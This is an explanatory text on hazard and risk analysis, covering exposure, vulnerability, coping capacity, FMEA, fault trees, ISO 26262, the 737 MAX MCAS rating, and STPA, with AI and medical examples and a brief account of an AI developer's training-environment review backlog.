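# Hazard analysis and risk analysis, and the part that exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity play in catastrophic risk

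## What separates a hazard from a risk

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for what could cause harm and how. Risk analysis estimates how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers carry out both on chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and disaster agencies do the same for floods and earthquakes. Researchers have recently begun to apply both methods to advanced AI systems.

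A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone is within its reach. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A tank of chlorine in an empty desert is a serious hazard but poses almost no risk to anyone. Moving the tank behind a school would make the risk large without changing the hazard.

A textbook chapter, *Definitions and Terminology*, traces risk as a quantity to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who treated it as expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Finance still uses that definition. Engineers mostly assess risk by listing the hazards first and then assigning likelihoods and severities to them. Disaster scientists have split the problem further, into four factors that determine how much harm a hazard does: the hazard itself, what it can reach (exposure), how easily those people and things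 are damaged (vulnerability), and how well people can respond (coping capacity).

### The terms at one chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic liquid that turns to vapour when it escapes. The liquid is the hazard. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also used a chemical plant to introduce these ideas to AI researchers. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, known as Guide 51, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Government experts agreed on a longer definition in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). It defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property, or social,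 economic or environmental disruption. This definition excludes armed conflict, so an analyst who followed it strictly would list a flood at the plant but not a missile strike.

Neither definition requires anyone to be nearby. To reduce the hazard, the plant has to change the thing itself, for instance by switching to a less toxic substance. Guide 51 ranks such changes above guards and protective devices, and instructions to users last, because a safer design is likely to stay safer, whereas guards can fail, people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the toxic liquid an inherent hazard because it belongs to the plant's process. They call dangers that come from management, safety culture and the wider organisation systemic hazards.

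Exposure depends on what the vapour can reach. If the company builds far from houses, the liquid is just as poisonous, but a leak reaches fewer people. The UN General Assembly's experts defined exposure in terms of the people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets located in hazard-prone areas. That definition works well for floods and chemical clouds but poorly for a data leak, since the attacker may be on another continent. Hendrycks and Mazeika's looser definition, the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to a hazard, is more useful there. In their cybersecurity example, a company reduces exposure by keeping outside vendors away from the rooms that hold sensitive data.

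Some people will always have to work near the tank to run the plant. Their vulnerability is how easily the substance injures them, and protective clothing lowers it. Vulnerability depends on the hazard, so a suit that stops a splash of acid may be no help against a gas. The UN definition also includes the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person or a community more susceptible. Asthma can make a resident more vulnerable to a gas cloud, and so can a draughty house.

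Coping capacity is the ability to manage bad conditions with the skills and resources at hand. At the plant, a rehearsed evacuation plan is an example. The UN experts held that the capacity to cope needs continuing awareness, resources and good management in normal times as well as in emergencies, and they counted training and field exercises as part of preparedness. An evacuation plan is worth much less if the neighbourhood has never practised it. Coping capacity overlaps a little with exposure, since an evacuation works by moving people out of the vapour's reach. Timing usually separates the two, because distance from the houses protects residents every day, while the evacuation plan protects them only once someone raises the alarm.

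PreventionWeb, the UN disaster-risk office's information site, warns against treating coping capacity as the opposite of vulnerability, because poor and vulnerable people have capacities too. The street nearest the plant may be full of frail pensioners who know one another, keep a list of who needs a lift, and can all evacuate in ten minutes. An analyst who scored only their frailty would overestimate casualties.

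Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Corrosion occurs in whichever pipe has the right chemical conditions, but a saboteur looks for an unlocked valve, and looks for another once that one is locked. This makes the likelihood of an attack harder to estimate, because the record of past attacks reflects defences that attackers have since studied. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, note that "threat" is mainly a security term but also accept "the threat of an earthquake", which involves no intent.

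The UN experts define disaster risk as the potential loss of life, injury or damage to assets in a given period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Guide 51 uses only two parts, the probability of harm and its severity, but they cover most of the same content, because the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The four-part definition is more practical in that each part suggests a different remedy, and often a different person to carry it out. For example, the plant's chemists can change the substance, but only a planning authority can keep new houses away from the fence.

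### What each analysis produces

The standard account of what a risk analysis contains comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduced it to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and each scenario gets a likelihood and a measure of damage. The result is a table, and for Kaplan and Garrick the whole table is the risk, not any single number someone might distil from it. For the plant it could look like this, with figures invented for the purpose:

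| What can happen | How likely in a year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A hose leaks while a crew unloads a tanker | 1 in 20 | Two workers need treatment |
| A corroded pipe splits and vapour drifts off the site | 1 in 2,000 | Thirty residents go to hospital |
| The main storage tank ruptures | 1 in 200,000 | Several hundred people die |

A risk analysis with the likelihoods removed is close to a hazard analysis. Kaplan and Garrick defined hazard in a similar way in a footnote, as the list of scenarios and consequences without their likelihoods. A working hazard analysis would also record causes, such as a worn hose, corrosion, or an operator opening the wrong valve. It produces a list of hazards and the ways each could lead to harm, while a risk analysis produces likelihoods and consequences.

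The plant's four measures act on different cells of the table. A less toxic substance improves the right-hand column in every row. Distance from houses helps with the split pipe and the ruptured tank but not with the crew at the tanker. Protective clothing mostly helps the crew and does little in the other two cases. The evacuation plan helps residents if the cloud takes long enough to arrive. None of the four makes leaks rarer, which would take better hoses and more frequent inspections. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count those as reducing the hazard, because they use "hazard" to cover how common a danger is as well as how severe.

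Without the likelihoods in the middle column, a manager cannot tell which row to spend the next million dollars on. The tank rupture is by far the worst outcome on the list, but the hose incident is the one the crew will probably see during their careers. Likelihood estimates in turn depend on hazard analysis, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a scenario that nobody has thought of. This is why courses in emergency planning, such as Charles Sturt University's *Risks vs Hazards*, teach students to identify and analyse the hazards before they try to identify the risk.

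That second point was already in dispute in 1981. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American estimate of the dangers of nuclear power plants, had argued that the number of possible accidents is infinite but an analysis can list only some of them, so the ones to worry about are those left out. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a valid point about the method, but not as a reason to avoid building reactors, because any alternative would also need a risk analysis, and that analysis would have the same gap. They proposed adding a row to the list, labelled "other", for every accident the analysts had not imagined, and then asking what probability to assign it. Some evidence is always available for this, because an accident that had already happened would have its own row, so nothing under "other" has happened yet.

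The absence of surprises is more reassuring when the record is long. It is informative for a type of plant with thousands of years of combined operation, but it provides little information about a three-year-old technology, for which the "other" row may hold most of the risk.

Likelihoods also depend on who is estimating them. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a case in Los Angeles in which someone had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in for his post was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Similarly, a maintenance worker who has seen the corroded weld will put the chance of a split pipe far higher than a manager who has not. Kaplan and Garrick counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. More safeguards reduce risk, but in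 their view never to zero. They gave the example of the ocean, a hazard that is very risky to cross in a rowboat and only slightly risky to cross in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

### The two analyses as steps in a process

Organisations usually meet these ideas as part of a larger procedure. The most general is ISO 31000, the international guideline published as ISO's *Risk management* (2018), which divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding and describing what could happen. Analysis means working out how likely the events are, what consequences they would have, and how well existing controls work. Evaluation means comparing the results with criteria the organisation has already set, and deciding whether to act, study the matter further or leave things as they are.

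Hazard analysis belongs mainly to the first step and risk analysis to the second. At the plant, a team first walks the site and lists the ways the tank, pipes and hoses could fail. It then estimates how often each failure would happen and how many casualties it would cause. Finally, the company compares its one-in-2,000 chance of a vapour cloud over the neighbours with the limit that it or its regulator has adopted. The order is looser in practice, because the team often goes back to look for a missed cause when an estimate looks wrong.

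ISO 31000 doesn't fit this distinction neatly, however. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad, so a rise in demand for a plant's product counts as much as a leak. The standard defines "risk source" but not "hazard". In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer Guide 51 for AI. They argue that ISO 31000 is chiefly about risks to an organisation and its goals, whereas the risks of advanced AI fall on society as well as on the developer. The same reasoning applies to any plant with neighbours, because a company can meet all of its own objectives while people outside the fence bear most of the danger. The wording may change, since a third edition of ISO 31000 is at the committee-draft stage.

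### Where usage varies

These documents use the same terms with different scopes. In ISO 31000, "risk analysis" starts after identification is complete, while in Guide 51 it includes finding the hazards. The scope of "hazard analysis" also varies, because teams often score each hazard for severity and likelihood as they list it, and a document with that title may already contain a rough risk rating. It is safest to check whether the document gives likelihoods and rely less on its title.

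Disaster scientists often include probability in the definition of a hazard. In PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, the hazard component of a risk assessment is the probability of an earthquake or cyclone of a given intensity at a given place. A "hazard map" of this sort shows likelihoods, but it is not a risk map because it leaves out who lives there and how well their houses would hold up. The distinction is harder to make in French, because *risque* can mean either "hazard" or "risk", according to the IEC (2013), which maintains an international vocabulary for electrical engineers.

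Repeated attempts to agree on one set of definitions have failed, and Aven and colleagues concluded that such agreement is not realistic. Their glossary lists seven acceptable definitions of risk. The lack of a single definition matters less than it might seem, because all seven involve something that might happen and that somebody would mind, and the practical disagreements are mostly about which step of the work each label covers.

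Confusing hazard with risk has more serious consequences in AI, because most of the published numbers describe hazards. A developer may test how much a model knows about writing malicious software and compare the score with a capability threshold, the level at which it has promised extra safeguards. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself. The score is an input to a risk estimate, but it leaves out who would misuse the model, against which targets and by what route, and it doesn't measure harm or likelihood. Similarly, any analysis of the plant would need a toxicity figure for its liquid, but the neighbours couldn't judge from that figure alone how worried to be.

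In statistics, a "hazard rate" is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred already. Despite the name, it is a likelihood, and it belongs in the middle column of Kaplan and Garrick's table. A valve with a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per year has about a one per cent chance of failing in the next twelve months and about a 26 per cent chance of failing at some point in thirty years. The rate is the same whether the valve holds back chlorine or tap water, so it does not measure the harm a failure could cause. Writers on human extinction use the term in this sense when they give a hazard rate per century.

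## How hazards are found and rated component by component

The most direct way to list what can go wrong in a system is to ask how each part could fail. Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) start with a single part or step and trace the harm its failure could cause, while those using a fault tree start with the harm and trace its possible causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) draws the same contrast in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report prompted by two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Carmakers also rate each hazard to decide how much care the electronics behind it need.

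### Failure mode and effects analysis

Carmakers have used FMEA since the late 1960s, according to SAE International, an engineering standards body. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) also mentions its use on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants. The method produces a table with one row for each failure mode, a particular way a component or step can fail.

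The table below is a hypothetical example. A hospital uses an AI model to turn scanned discharge letters into medication lists, and a pharmacist checks each list before handing out the drugs.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | S | Cause | O | Control | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each dose | Writes a dangerously high dose | Patient may die | 10 | Scanner loses a decimal point, or model copies the wrong line | 2 | Pharmacist compares list with scan | 5 | 100 |
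| List every drug | Leaves a drug out | Illness gets worse | 7 | Letter is very long | 4 | Family doctor compares list with the old one | 5 | 140 |
| Follow the hospital's layout | Puts headings in the wrong order | Clerk retypes the page | 2 | Hospital changed its template | 9 | None | 10 | 180 |

A team fills in each row from left to right, starting with a function the system must perform and a way it could go wrong. Functions suit AI better than components because a neural network does not divide neatly into parts. The team then records the effect and scores its severity (S) from 1 to 10, and records the cause and scores how often it occurs (O). The last score, for detection (D), depends on the controls that might catch the fault in time.

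*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes the usual detection scale, on which a score of 10 means that nobody could catch the fault. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, with 10 for the faults most likely to be caught. A team has to settle the scale's direction before it starts, because the reversed scale would put the faults that are easiest to catch at the top of the priority list.

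The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. It works on the highest numbers first, so in this example the hospital would fix its headings before the lethal doses.

Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks, though the individual scores are fine. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse. The statistician Wheeler compares multiplying ranks to dividing 60 degrees by 80 degrees and expecting the answer to mean something.

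Replacing the ranks with invented quantities shows how far off the scores can be. Suppose one list in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, the pharmacist misses one such error in 100, and the hospital values the harm at $5 million. The expected loss is $5 per letter. If one letter in five has wrong headings and each such letter costs a dollar of a clerk's time, the expected loss is 20 cents per letter. The dose problem's expected loss is 25 times as large, but its score is little more than half that of the heading problem.

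The same distortion affects which fixes the team chooses. An automatic layout check might cut the detection score for headings from 10 to 2 and lower the total by 144 points. Software that blocks any dose above the published maximum might cut the detection score for doses from 5 to 2 and lower the total by only 60. A manager whose target is to lower the total would buy the layout check.

Wheeler found that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products. A product of 360 looks moderate but is higher than those of 862 combinations, and 15 quite different problems share it. One is a dangerous fault that affects about one car in three and that engineers have a fair chance of catching at the design stage. Another is an equally common cosmetic flaw that they have no chance of catching. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) similarly calls the method "seriously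 flawed" and adds that it is unevenly sensitive to small changes in the scores.

Practitioners had partly worked around this. Under the older car-industry rules, a severity of 9 or 10 called for attention whatever the product, so the dose row would have been flagged (Quality Digest, 2020). Wheeler proposed writing the scores side by side as a three-digit code with severity first, which involves no arithmetic. One reader objected that 811 would then outrank 799, although the 799 fault is nearly as severe, very common and almost impossible to detect. The objection seems fair, because putting severity first avoids the false arithmetic but doesn't settle how much severity should count.

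The industry has since moved to look-up tables. AIAG (2019), an American car-industry association, announced that its new joint handbook with the German industry replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". The tables give severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. They still involve judgement, but the people who wrote them looked at the combinations and decided which should come first.

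The list of failure modes is useful even if the scores are not. Wheeler says he never uses FMEA himself, but accepts that before production, when there are no data, it can help a team see whether it has overlooked anything. There is less evidence for its use in AI. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and concluded that FMEA could give such work a useful structure, though the pace of the industry would make it hard to adopt. The practitioners were giving first impressions, since they had no background in safety engineering and had heard about five minutes of explanation, with a car tyre as the example.

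### Fault trees

An FMEA examines one failure at a time, but many accidents happen only when several failures combine. A fault tree covers these combinations. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, lists what could cause it, and then does the same for each cause. "Gates" join the causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must happen to produce the event above, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

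For the hospital, the top event is a patient receiving a dangerous dose. This happens only if the list contains the dose and the pharmacist misses it, so an AND gate joins those events. The list can be wrong because the scanner loses a decimal point or the model copies the wrong line, so an OR gate joins those causes.

Suppose the scanner loses a decimal point in 6 letters out of 100,000 and the model copies the wrong line in 4 out of 100,000. For an OR gate the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, to avoid counting twice the letters in which both happen:

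P(wrong list) = 0.00006 + 0.00004 − (0.00006 × 0.00004) ≈ 0.0001

The overlap is negligible here, and the answer is one letter in 10,000. For an AND gate the analyst multiplies. If the pharmacist misses one error in 100:

P(dangerous dose reaches patient) = 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one letter in a million. A hospital that handles 100,000 letters a year would expect one such accident in ten years.

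Both calculations assume that the causes are independent, and for the AND gate the assumption is false. The pharmacist compares the list with the scan. If the scanner has lost the decimal point, the list and the scan agree, and the pharmacist has no reason to object. The correct rule for an AND gate uses the chance of the second event given that the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

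The pharmacist still misses one in 100 errors where someone copied the wrong line, but might miss every scanning error. In that case, the total is 0.00006 × 1 + 0.00004 × 0.01, or about 60 in a million, and the hospital should expect about six accidents a year. Even if the pharmacist caught half of the scanning errors through experience, the hospital should still expect about three.

Every number in the first tree could have come from a careful test. If an auditor planted mistakes in finished lists, the pharmacist would miss only one in 100, because those mistakes would not appear in the scan. The problem would not show up in the arithmetic either. Someone has to know where the pharmacist's picture of the letter comes from, and then redraw the tree so that a scanning error leads almost straight to the top event. Once someone has noticed the problem, the pharmacist can easily avoid it by checking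 against the original prescription.

### How carmakers set a safety level

ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out the standard's procedure for "hazard analysis and risk assessment". *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives a detailed worked example for a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane.

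The analysts first looked for hazards, partly through a hazard and operability study, which applies a fixed set of guidewords to each of a system's functions. For the function "calculate the steering needed to return to the path", they considered a system that calculates nothing, too much, too little, the right amount in the wrong direction, or a correction when the car needs none. They listed 153 malfunctions across 24 functions, and 113 of these could lead to at least one of five hazards for the whole vehicle, such as the car drifting out of its lane or the system switching off without warning.

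They then rated each hazard in a range of driving situations, using three scales from the standard:

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
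| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Level D requires the most rigorous engineering and level A the least. Below A, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. The standard gives the levels in a look-up table, but when all three classes are 1 or higher, adding the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Wheeler would also object to adding ranks. Addition is defensible if each step up a scale multiplies the risk by about the same amount, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. However, it is hard to show that the step from a severe injury to a likely death is the same size as the others.

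"Exposure" here means the chance that the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, which is narrower than its meaning in disaster science. High-speed driving on a divided highway is in the top exposure class because it takes up more than 10 per cent of operating time. The safety level determines how hard the engineers must work to prevent the electronics from failing, but none of the three scales measures how likely that failure is.

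Controllability is a form of coping capacity. The standard defines it as the ability to avoid harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved", who include the driver, passengers and people near the car. So this "hazard analysis" includes two of the factors that disaster scientists treat separately from the hazard.

NHTSA's results depended heavily on that rating. With an attentive driver, four of the five hazards were rated level B. All four rose to level D, the highest, when the analysts considered a car that steers and controls its own speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road but has stopped doing so. The electronics and the possible crash were the same in both cases. The analysts doubted the driver partly because of reports of misuse and studies in which people took from 0.7 to about 10 seconds to respond or look back at the road. For highly automated cars, some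 of which may have no steering wheel, they found no clear guidance in the standard and assumed that nobody could intervene.

The remaining hazard, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, stayed at D throughout. Even an attentive driver may have no time to correct that.

Assumptions about coping can also appear outside the driver's column. NHTSA notes that an unwanted turn may get a lower level as a braking hazard than as a steering hazard, because the brake analysts assume that the steering still works. The steering analysts likewise assume that the brakes work. A power failure that disabled both would make both assumptions false, as the bad scan did for the hospital.

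### The severity rating on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from one sensor was enough to set it off. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

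Boeing's analysts identified the hazard that MCAS would act when it should not and move the stabiliser as far as it could. They rated this hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and covers faults that leave the crew with less control or more work. The NTSB found that the analysts had assumed the pilots would respond in time. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed this assumption, and Boeing made it for flight controls on all its models.

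Boeing also tested the rating with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how the pilots reacted, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also shook the captain's control column, which is the warning for a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In a fault tree, the sensor would sit under both sides of the AND gate, because it made MCAS push the nose down and gave the pilots several other problems to think about at the same time.

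Three crews faced this fault. The first, on a Lion Air flight, countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned, so the captain cut it off again and the crew flew by hand until they landed. On that aircraft's next flight, in October 2018, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew countered all but the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew appears to have used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that the power was back on near the end, and MCAS acted once more. All 157 people on board died.

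The rating "major" reasonably describes what happened on the flight that landed but is badly wrong for the other two, so the severity of this fault did not depend on the software alone. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that survived, had reacted as Boeing assumed. It criticised the method of assessment and left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the foreign investigators.

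The rating mattered because it set the requirements for equipment, procedures and training, and a "major" hazard calls for less protection than a "catastrophic" one. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault before they assume a prompt response, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing such assumptions. A joint FAA and industry study had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. ISO 26262 makes this judgement easier for a reviewer to find and challenge because it puts the controllability score in its own column, whereas Boeing's assessment included it in the "major" rating.

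### Harm when nothing fails

A car can also crash when every component works as designed. For example, a low sun can blind a camera that has no fault. ISO 26262 does not cover such cases because it excludes how well a system performs when working normally. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", was written to fill this gap and covers the limits of sensors and algorithms as well as foreseeable misuse.

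Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 forerunner of this standard to a hypothetical motorway-driving system in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. They found 59 events that could exceed the system's limits and 22 that involved foreseeable misuse. In one, the lane markings have disappeared and the system follows the car ahead, as designed, but that car's driver is swerving. An engineer who looked only for camera or steering failures would have missed this event. The experts they interviewed excluded deliberate abuse, such as fixing an object to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands.

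The standard sorts driving situations by whether the designers know about them and whether the system can handle them safely. When designers know that a situation is unsafe, they can improve the system or restrict where people may use it. Manufacturers look for unknown unsafe situations through structured brainstorming, simulation and test driving, and when a test drive reveals a new one, they can simulate many variations of it. The experts thought it unlikely that anyone would ever find them all. Any situations that remain unknown belong in the row that Kaplan and Garrick labelled "other".

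For AI in vehicles, the main addition is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions in AI components and ISO 21448 to cases where a model works but its output is not good enough. It adds a way to turn safety goals for the vehicle into requirements for a model, and a safety analysis of the data used for training and testing. It also covers monitoring on the road and reapproval after retraining. ISO judged that AI had too many uses and was changing too fast for detailed rules on what makes a product safe enough, so each project has to build its own argument from evidence. In February 2026, ISO marked the specification as due for revision.

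ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. The people who train a pedestrian-detection model therefore get their safety requirements from someone else's assessment. If that assessment assumed an attentive driver, their target for how often the model may miss a pedestrian also depends on that assumption.

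## How systemic hazards are found

A systemic hazard arises from the organisation, incentives and interactions around a system rather than from one faulty part. For example, an engineer who inspects a pedestrian detector will not find a wrong assumption about drivers if someone else made it when setting the detector's performance target.

Engineers can look for systemic hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed with John Thomas. The engineers draw a diagram of who and what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators where they matter, and then work out how each control action could lead to harm.

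### Culture, pressure and ignored alarms

Hendrycks and Mazeika list about ten conditions in and around an organisation that affect how likely accidents are. One is safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who build a system. They quote a judgement that it is the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. Another is competitive pressure, which can lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs. A third is alarm fatigue, which sets in when operators have heard so many warnings that they stop responding. The list also includes how much computing power the safety team gets and how much it costs to add a safety feature.

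None of these conditions hurts anyone directly, but one of them can weaken several safeguards at once. A chemical company in a hurry may put off an inspection, run the night shift with fewer operators, and cancel the evacuation drill. An analyst building a fault tree would probably treat these three safeguards against a toxic release as independent.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and receives a score. Staff were creating environments faster than the company's tools could check them. Alerts that needed a person's attention piled up, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April Anthropic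 froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt much of the review process. More than 10 per cent of the environments had some problem. It isn't clear why the reviewers misjudged those alerts, but one would expect alarm fatigue when a backlog is growing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think it more useful to ask how various factors contributed to an accident than to work backwards to a single "root cause". Tracing an accident to one triggering event leaves out feedback loops and indirect causes. For example, an investigator who stops at the reviewer who dismissed a warning might overlook the reviewer's queue, which a replacement would also have faced. However, almost anything can count as a contributing factor, so an analyst needs some way to decide where to stop.

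"Systemic hazard" is easy to confuse with "systemic risk", which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that could have large effects across the European market or society. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The legal term concerns how far harm could spread, while Hendrycks and Mazeika's concerns where it comes from. A hospital ward where nurses have learned to mute a faulty monitor has a systemic hazard, but it poses no systemic risk in the EU's sense. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen might pose such a risk even if its developer has an excellent safety culture.

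### Leveson's accident model

Older methods treat an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems* that this approach works less well for systems that contain a lot of software. In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a different model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It treats safety as an emergent property, which belongs to the whole system and can't be found by examining the parts separately.

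NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from the landing legs. The jolt of the legs unfolding high above the surface probably made their sensors register a touchdown, and the software, as written, responded by shutting off the engines. Neither the sensors nor the software had broken. Sensors of that type often gave a brief false signal when the legs moved, but whoever wrote the software's requirements had not made sure that it would ignore this expected signal.

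In Leveson's model, safety depends on control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the state the process is in. For a human controller, this is what the person believes about that state. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, for instance because feedback is missing or the process model is wrong.

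The 737 MAX crews fit this description. They were controllers, the stabiliser was part of what they controlled, using the cut-off switches was one of their control actions, and the false alerts were poor feedback.

The same scheme extends upwards to managers, who control engineers through budgets and deadlines and receive reports in return. It also covers regulators, who control the company through rules and inspections. An analyst can therefore represent competitive pressure in a control diagram as a deadline that a particular manager sets for a particular team, and show whether the team can report that the deadline is too short. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table, this pressure could appear only as a vague entry under "cause".

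### The four steps of STPA

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to a system that researchers were designing in the Netherlands to warn doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system uses a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of statistical model, to estimate the chance of sepsis before a doctor would suspect it, and the doctor decides what to do with the warning.

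Analysts first identify losses and hazards. A loss is damage to something that matters to the people affected. For the sepsis system, the analysts listed death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of the patient's privacy. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to one of these losses, such as a doctor misdiagnosing a baby. The analysts also draw a boundary around the part of the world that the people involved can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this to repairing a roof, where the builders can fence the edge of the roof they are working on but not the neighbour's.

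In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. Controllers with the most authority go at the top, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The sepsis project needed three diagrams, one each for data collection, model development and use on the ward. In the data collection diagram, the controllers included the hospital's database manager and the teams that collected and processed the data, and they controlled the dataset.

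Drawing a diagram of the ward raised the question of whether doctors may ignore the warning, which no test of the model would have raised. If they may, the warning is feedback, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is effectively controlling them. Although the model is the same in both cases, a false alarm leads directly to treatment only when doctors must act on it.

In the third step, the analysts go through each control action and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. There are four to consider. Here they are for a doctor who is treating babies with suspected sepsis, with examples invented for the purpose:

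| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The doctor orders no blood test for a baby who has sepsis |
| The controller takes it when it does harm | The doctor takes blood from a healthy, very small baby after a false alarm |
| The timing or order is wrong | The doctor orders the test hours after the warning |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The doctor ends a course of antibiotics too early |

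Each entry is an unsafe control action. A full description gives the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard it leads to. The circumstances matter because the same action, such as a blood test, can be safe in some and unsafe in others.

The last step is to work out the loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. A doctor might skip the test because they misunderstood the warning, because the warning never arrived, or because the developers trained the model on data that lacked an important variable. The analysts then turn each scenario into a requirement. For example, if doctors misread the warning, the screen might have to show which measurements triggered it.

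Rismani and colleagues point out that this model could pass an accuracy or fairness audit and the baby could still die because the doctor trusted an imperfect warning too much. Good results from testing the model alone would not rule that out, so the analysis has to include the doctor.

### Assuming the worst about the surroundings

Leveson and Thomas's handbook defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in its surroundings. At the chemical plant, the hazard would be "toxic vapour is outside its container". The analyst assumes that the wind is blowing towards the houses and that everyone is at home, without estimating how often that is true.

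STPA therefore deliberately leaves out both likelihood and exposure. The plant's engineers can control the tank, but they cannot control the wind or prevent a future council from approving a school next door. Neither matters if the vapour stays in the tank. The drawback is that STPA can produce the same list of hazards for a tank in an empty desert and a tank behind a school.

Exposure still enters the analysis through the choice of losses. Someone has to decide whose injuries count, and if the analysts forget the people who live downwind, later steps are unlikely to add them.

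STPA also treats coping differently from ISO 26262, in which engineers score from 0 to 3 whether a driver could avoid the harm. An STPA analyst includes the driver in the diagram as a controller and has to work out what the driver would need to see and believe to react in time. This is more useful than choosing a score, but it does not guarantee a better answer. Boeing's analysts could have included the pilots, the switches and the stabiliser in such a diagram and still left out the false stall warning.

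### An accidental penalty in training

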